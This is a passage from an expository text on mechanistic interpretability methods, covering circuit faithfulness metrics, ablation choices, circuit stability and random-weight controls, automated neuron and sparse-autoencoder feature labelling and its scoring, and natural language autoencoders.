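Scores for single prompts varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit behaves differently from the model on many prompts. Like recovery scores, these ratios can become huge when the denominator is close to zero. Ratios far from 1 occur for other tasks too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in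 a Gemma model.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a small compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that relied on resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, and found them imperfect. Versions of all three that work on edges perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

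The right ablation for IOI also depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. If the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, zero ablation is appropriate. If it only has to choose between the names, mean ablation over similar sentences is better. Readers can't tell which of these claims the researcher tested unless the faithfulness score comes with a description of the ablation.

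### Hypothesis tests and random circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if the data rule out a share between 40% and 60%.
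- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

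The equivalence test doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a circuit that falls 0.01 short on every prompt fails it. A circuit passes the first two tests when the data don't reveal a problem, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

Their minimality test also differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion because it removes an edge from an otherwise intact circuit. In the example above, it would therefore count the link between a and b as unnecessary, since c and d still produce the answer. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges of the IOI circuit and 50% of those of the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these edges may be backups that the model uses when other parts fail.

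In a more lenient test, they compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This rules out chance as an explanation for their scores, but the test is easier to pass than it seems, because a random circuit can fail by missing one important edge. If a mechanism needs 50 edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

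Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four circuits in trained models did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. But removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they used activations from a corrupted prompt, though not when they used zero ablation. This agrees with the earlier finding that replacing 26 heads can do more damage than replacing all 144, and it means that damage alone can't show which circuit is better.

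### Several circuits in one small network

A circuit with a perfect score may not be the only one in the network that has one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looked for such circuits in networks small enough that every possible circuit could be checked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

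They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

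Very different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either is true. The two have different intermediate steps, so they can't both be literal descriptions of what the same neurons compute.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

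Some of these circuits differ only by an unnecessary edge, and a minimality test would exclude them. The search also required circuits to match only the network's output. A completeness test would exclude more, because it requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after further parts are removed from both. The researchers suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving components out. They found that preferring the smallest circuit did not leave just one, because several could be equally small. The result is firm for networks of this size, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know how many alternatives to the IOI circuit exist.

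### Circuits that change with the data

In language models, researchers can instead check whether a search finds the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applies this check to edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG applies attribution patching to edges and averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. The search averages each edge's estimated effect over a dataset and keeps the edges with the largest effects.

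They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, choosing prompts at random with replacement, and repeated the search on each. This procedure, called the bootstrap, imitates the variation one would see with a different sample of prompts. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 edges have a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54. Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.561. It was about 0.80 with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrase figure excludes one task.

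The search settings mattered even more. The researchers ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one. On Greater-Than, one comparison gave an index of 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three, yet both gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, with a single shared edge. This is weaker evidence because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a credible explanation.

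Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge differed between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. Estimating the effects with attribution patching added noise, often raising the standard deviation above the average. If edges are ranked by such estimates and the list is cut at a fixed point, small changes in the data can produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally good, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability.

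They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The index treats all edges alike, so a circuit can fall below this threshold even when its core edges are stable and only its peripheral edges change. Reporting how often each edge appears would also be useful.

A circuit may work best on prompts other than those used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes second scored −0.12 on such prompts and 0.20 on prompts where it comes first. A circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes first scored −0.25 when it came second and 0.12 when it came first. The first circuit therefore did better on both kinds of prompt, though neither circuit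 scored close to 1, the full model's score.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise produce about 50 positive results.

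The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers tested whether the model's average activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment. Several directions in several layers did at the 5% significance level, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. The classifier succeeded because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

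Neither analysis searched for circuits, so the demonstration doesn't itself show that circuits in trained models are artefacts. The paper cites other work for that concern, including the search through small networks, which also found explanations in random ones. Testing a circuit's faithfulness doesn't necessarily rule out an artefact, because the test compares the circuit with the network it came from, and part of a random network may reproduce that network's output.

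The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights, the same control that is useful for alignment maps. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained version of the model. None of these controls can help researchers choose between two circuits that both work in the trained model and fail in the random one.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which components belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the explanation of what each component does. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the change should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should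 make no difference. For components outside the circuit, the replacement activations can come from any input.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues follows the same logic on a smaller scale. They had proposed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name. The logit difference hardly changed when they replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position. Using outputs from sentences that altered the position signal reduced it by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. If the name itself had mattered much at this step, the first replacement would have changed the logit difference more.

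Causal scrubbing can therefore reject an explanation that leaves out information the model uses. It has more trouble with other errors:

- An explanation can be too detailed. If it claims that a head responds to one exact sentence, the only permitted replacement comes from the same sentence, so nothing changes and the explanation passes.
- An explanation can leave out a redundant part. In the example with two chains, replacing the activations of c and d has no effect as long as a and b are intact, so the incomplete circuit passes.
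- Effects can cancel in an average. A replacement that raises the logit difference on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest leaves the mean unchanged.

The full method also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. If we ignore MLP layers and token positions, a path through GPT-2 small can go through any one of 12 heads or skip the layer at each of the 12 layers, which gives 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths. Therefore, researchers often use path patching, which tests whether a path matters without requiring an explanation of each component on it.

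### Confidence bounds for a faithfulness score

Any of these scores is an average over some prompts and some interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state both populations before measuring anything. The quantity they estimate is then

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as a recovery score clipped to that range.

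The choice of Π can determine the result. In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 neurons to the 256 whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped some of these neurons' activations between two images, in both the original and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks still predicted the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct because each measures agreement over a different population of interventions.

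The second part of the proposal deals with repeated checking. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted probability of error. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.030. But a researcher who looks at the result after every test and stops when it is favourable has many chances to be misled. One solution is to divide the 5% among all possible stopping points, using δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²) in place of δ. These amounts add up to exactly δ over all n, so the bounds hold at every point simultaneously. The margin after 2,000 tests grows to 0.070.

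A second method gives much narrower bounds when the scores vary little. It imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a candidate value m for the true average:

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

The gambler must choose each stake λ before seeing the next score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which the money reaches 20 units, no matter how often they check.

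Asiaee applied both methods to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by restoring each circuit's clean activations in corrupted runs. For a circuit of 13 heads, the average recovery was 0.972. The betting method established a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests and at least 0.95 after 357. The first method needed 1,875 tests for 0.90 and had not established 0.95 after 2,000.

However, a circuit of only three name mover heads also passed 0.90, after 110 tests, with an average recovery of 0.964. Restoring these heads is enough because, as before, their clean outputs already carry the right name. The bounds make the recovery figure reliable, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. Cutting off scores above 1 also hides cases where a circuit overshoots. Asiaee says more generally that the method solves the estimation problem but leaves open whether the explanation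 captures the right causal structure.

A researcher may also want to focus on interventions where the claim seems likely to fail. The average score still estimates the average over Π if they weight each score by that type of intervention's share of Π divided by its share of the tests. For example, if one type makes up 10% of Π but 37% of the tests, its scores get a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and the others get a weight of 0.90/0.63, or 1.43.

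### When it matters that a circuit is not unique

One reply to the problem of rival circuits is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses this pragmatic view, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. The paper compares rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position and treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions.

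The reply works for claims that state which interventions they cover. In the example with two chains, "a and b are enough to produce the answer when everything else is ablated" is true even though c and d are also enough. But the analogy with mechanics holds only if the rival explanations predict the same result for every intervention that matters to the user. Someone who believed that a and b were the whole mechanism would expect removing a to stop the behaviour, and it wouldn't. The chain missing from that explanation matters most to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour or show that a model lacks it.

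### What the MIB benchmark compares

A circuit's score depends on the ablation, metric and prompts, so methods for finding circuits can be compared fairly only when these are the same. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides shared conditions in two tracks. The first compares methods for finding circuits, and the second compares methods for finding the directions or features that represent a given variable.

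In the first track, each method submits circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the result is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method can't do well by picking the one size at which its circuit looks best. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep performed best in the original benchmark. In the second track, methods trained with labelled examples did best, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

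The first track ranks methods by how well their circuits preserve the model's behaviour, so two methods can score equally well with different circuits. Entrants in the shared task improved their results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. This suggests that some of the variation Méloux and colleagues measured is noise that better searches can remove.

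## Labelling neurons and features with a language model, and scoring the labels

Finding the components of a circuit doesn't show what each one responds to. Wang and colleagues worked this out by hand for 26 attention heads, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine one at a time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short label for each one and then score the labels. Many later papers follow the same two steps. A label describes a neuron's behaviour across many texts, unlike a verbaliser's description.

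### Writing a label and simulating the neuron

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and collect the excerpts in which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts, each with the neuron's activation next to it, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and the text of ten excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at every token. Bills and colleagues call this step simulation.
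4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If a_i is the real activation at token i, s_i is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

Suppose a neuron labelled "days of the week" has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 on "The shop opens on Monday", and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 and 10. The score is the correlation between the two lists, which is 0.875. Predictions half as large would get the same score, because correlation ignores scale.

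OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This was an early form of the experiments that interpretability agents now run on their own.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than labels from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a person's.

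The choice of excerpts is a more lasting problem. Five of the ten came from the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong label can get a perfect score on such a sample. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the error will show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%.

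### Detection and fuzzing

Because single neurons rarely isolate one concept, most later work labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a long list of directions:

ĥ = b + z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m

Here b is a constant vector, the d_k are the learned directions, and z_k is the activation of feature k. Training keeps nearly all of the z_k at zero on any given token. One autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied had 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at once. In all the autoencoders they tried, features got much better labels than neurons did.

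With so many features, simulation becomes expensive, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. The table gives the estimated cost with Llama 70B and 100 passages per feature. The last column compares each score with people's ratings of 81 labels.

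| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing reveal different errors. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, and its label is "the word *the*". The label scores well on fuzzing, since the wrongly marked tokens are usually other words, but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains "the".

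A label also depends on the passages used to write it. Labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were narrow and missed many passages where it fired weakly. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths covered more of these but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Later papers have changed the scores as well as the labels, which makes results hard to compare. Paulo and colleagues reported detection as an accuracy, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the area under a curve that combines all possible thresholds. The latter paper attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a structured language instead of free prose and scores each label on six different tests.

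A low score can mean that the feature has no simple meaning or that the language model described it badly. To separate the two, EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* scores features without writing labels.

### Rare features and the base rate

A feature of a sparse autoencoder is silent on nearly all text, so a label can be right about most tokens without being much use. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Its label matches 600 of these and 900 others:

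| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label matches | 600 | 900 |
| Label doesn't match | 400 | 98,100 |

Recall, the share of firing tokens that the label matches, is 600/1,000, or 60%. Precision, the share of the label's matches on which the feature fires, is 600/1,500, or 40%. Accuracy is (600 + 98,100)/100,000, or 98.7%. A label that never predicts firing would have a higher accuracy, 99.0%, despite a recall of zero. The real label does better on the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with 0.48 against 0.

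Researchers often avoid the imbalance by testing equal numbers of firing and silent examples, but this hides the false matches. On 100 firing and 100 silent tokens, the same label would match 60 firing tokens and, on average, 0.9 silent ones. Accuracy would be about 80%, and precision would appear to be 98.5% instead of 40%.

In principle, weighting each silent token by 99 corrects this, since silent tokens are 99 times as common. The expected number of false matches then rises to 90, and the precision is again 60/150, or 40%. In practice, 100 silent tokens are too few for the correction to be reliable. There is a 40% chance that none of them matches the label, which would give an estimated precision of 100%. One match would give 38%, and two would give 23%.

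Balanced tests are still common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a model with only a few active neurons per token. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from the strongest activations and then classified ten active and ten silent examples. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Because the test was the same for both models, this is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to label. The labels could still be imprecise. If the error rate were the same for active and silent examples, and a neuron fired on 1% of passages, only about 6% of the passages classified as active would actually activate it.

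A more efficient test is to look for examples that seem to fit the label but don't activate the feature, such as mentions of Tuesday for a feature labelled "days of the week". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, count these hard negatives among the stronger forms of evidence for a label. They also recommend checking that the label fits its own feature better than it fits similar features, and they consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples.

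### GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had received high scores, of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the label.

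GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" and not on "Thursday". Within this group of high-scoring labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help choose the best ones.

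The test is somewhat stricter than OpenAI's claim. OpenAI said a score of 0.8 means that the label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to "Philadelphia" would lose as much recall as one that responds equally to both. The stricter test does less to explain the missed "Thursday", which the label plainly covers.

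Some labels are also too vague to test. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained "related to". The label "pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Unlike a person, an automated scorer can't ask the labeller what was meant, so it has to pick an interpretation.

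### Scores that can't recognise a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scoring methods. They took the correct label for a neuron, represented as a list of which inputs it matches, and damaged the list in two ways. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the matches, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong matches as there were right ones, which imitates a label that is too general. A usable score should fall in both tests. The researchers required a fall of at least 0.001 on more than 90% of neurons.

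Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (IoU), and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU, also called the Jaccard index, here compares the inputs that the label matches with those on which the neuron fires.

Rare features explain most of the failures. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100,000 tokens, and a label matches those 10 and 10 others. The second column below gives this label's scores, which would all be 1 if it matched only the correct 10. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose meaning the researchers knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Its value is 1 if a score always ranks correct labels above wrong ones, and close to 0 if the ranking is random.

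| Score | With 10 wrong matches | Passes both tests | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9999 | No | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracies on firing and silent inputs) | 0.99995 | No | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.81 |
| IoU | 0.50 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | Yes | 0.88 |

The correlation that Bills and colleagues used therefore performs well if the sample is representative. When Oikarinen and colleagues took half the inputs from the strongest activations, correlation failed the extra-labels test and its ranking score fell from 0.88 to 0.66. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already rescored its labels on random text alone. The scores were significantly lower, though the autoencoder features still did better than the alternatives.

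Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum requirement, and a score that passes them can have other faults. Cosine similarity, for instance, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Random sampling also needs large samples for rare features. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 tokens will usually contain no token on which it fires.

### One neuron with several meanings

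Even a good score on representative text holds only for the kind of text in the sample. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear label, but a different one from the other two.

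Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets made up of the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in activation space, so a convincing set of examples isn't evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

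Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result mainly by the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, but they differ from one dataset to another. Some patterns hold more widely. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in Quora questions as their activation of neuron 275 increased.

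These neurons summarised whole sentences in an older model, so the figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to sparse autoencoder features. The choice of text still matters for these features. With one autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on 10 million tokens of web text. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share was 1%. Someone who used only the web text would have had no examples from which to label many features that do fire on other text.

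### Features from random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights control to this whole procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings. They also used the models as they were before training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

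The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the same token no longer had a consistent vector. Scores then fell almost to chance. Random weights are therefore enough for good scores, as long as the input has structure.

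The features were not the same, however. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t in the examples used to write its label, and from these shares the entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

The entropy H is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token, and 2 for a feature that is equally active on four. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

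Defenders of sparse autoencoders made similar arguments in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper. One commenter argued that features which fire on a single token are the easiest to label, because "fires on this token" is a simple prediction to check. This commenter looked up three features from random models in the paper's appendix, and all three were single-token features. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random models to be of much lower quality.

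Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had run a random-weights control on a one-layer model in 2023. That control produced many single-token features too, but Anthropic's researchers could not find sensible interpretations for most of the other features. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

The replies are a convincing defence of the features, which Heap and colleagues don't dispute, since they explicitly avoid claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. But those who replied also concede the paper's main finding, that correct but trivial labels can produce a high average score. The score measures how well labels predict activations, so evidence of learned computation also requires a comparison with random weights or a measure such as entropy.

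*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones on four measures, including label scores. The language model had been trained normally, so this result is harder to explain by the simplicity of its features.

### What makes a feature fire and what it does

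All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. OpenAI acknowledged that this leaves out the feature's effect. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels could be used to find neurons that affect the output. They used prompts, such as "The year after 2023 is", whose answers depended on a labelled concept. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. Neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than random ones, except for labels about numbers. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant tokens had much larger effects.

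They never found a single neuron that could change the answer, but other neurons may carry the same information, so this alone doesn't discredit the labels. The failure of whole groups chosen by their labels is stronger evidence against the labels, because a simple measure of activation picked out more effective groups in the same layers.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B with a clear effect but no simple trigger. Activating it made the model write words to do with reputation, yet its detection score was only 0.6. To score labels for such effects, they compared how probable a language model considers the label after reading two kinds of text:

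intervention score = average of [log p(label | text written with the feature changed) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the altered text raises the label's probability from 0.005 to 0.02, the score for that pair is log 4, or 1.39. Very strong interventions can score well simply by making the model repeat one word, so the researchers compared interventions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that seem uninterpretable may therefore be interpretable when labelled by their effect on the model's output.

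Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two cheap ways to write such labels. The first multiplies the feature's direction v by the unembedding matrix W_U, after the usual normalisation:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The largest and smallest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature directly promotes and suppresses most. The second method measures the feature's actual effect by setting it to a high value on 32 random prompts and recording which tokens' logits change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label. The first method uses only the weights and leaves out the effects of later layers, which may be why it worked worse in early layers.

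They compared these labels with ordinary ones on two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, one generated with this feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

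Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, while output-based labels usually did better on the output test. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best, scoring about 66% on the output test for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% for MLP features. A label that is too narrow can still pass the input test, because the test doesn't check whether text outside the label also activates the feature.

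Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the other 23%, the two described complementary aspects of the feature. One feature in the paper fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, its two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

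Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took features of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired in a public database and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so these features can fire but may not do so in ordinary writing.

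Amplifying a feature also raises the problem of unnatural activations. A label based on a very high value describes what the feature can do, and its effect at ordinary values may be weaker or different. A second error arises if the researcher replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, because that also removes whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

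h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here D is the matrix of feature directions, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. Suppose the unedited reconstruction lowers a logit difference by 0.4 and the edited one lowers it by 0.5. A researcher who compared the edited run with the original model would attribute the full 0.5 to the feature, although the edit accounts for only 0.1.

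## Reading activations through a model trained to describe them

To learn what a model represents at a particular word, researchers can have a verbaliser describe the activation there. Training a verbaliser is difficult because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues addressed this by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions from which another model could rebuild the activation. They work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used the method to examine Claude before release. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

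### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to rebuild activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, but from English text instead of a list of directions. An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the target model, which is the one under study:

- The verbaliser takes an activation h from one layer of the residual stream and writes a description z. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, which asks for four or five short passages.
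- The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ. It is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from, with a learned linear map at the end.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors, after scaling h to length 1:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and the reconstructions are off by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

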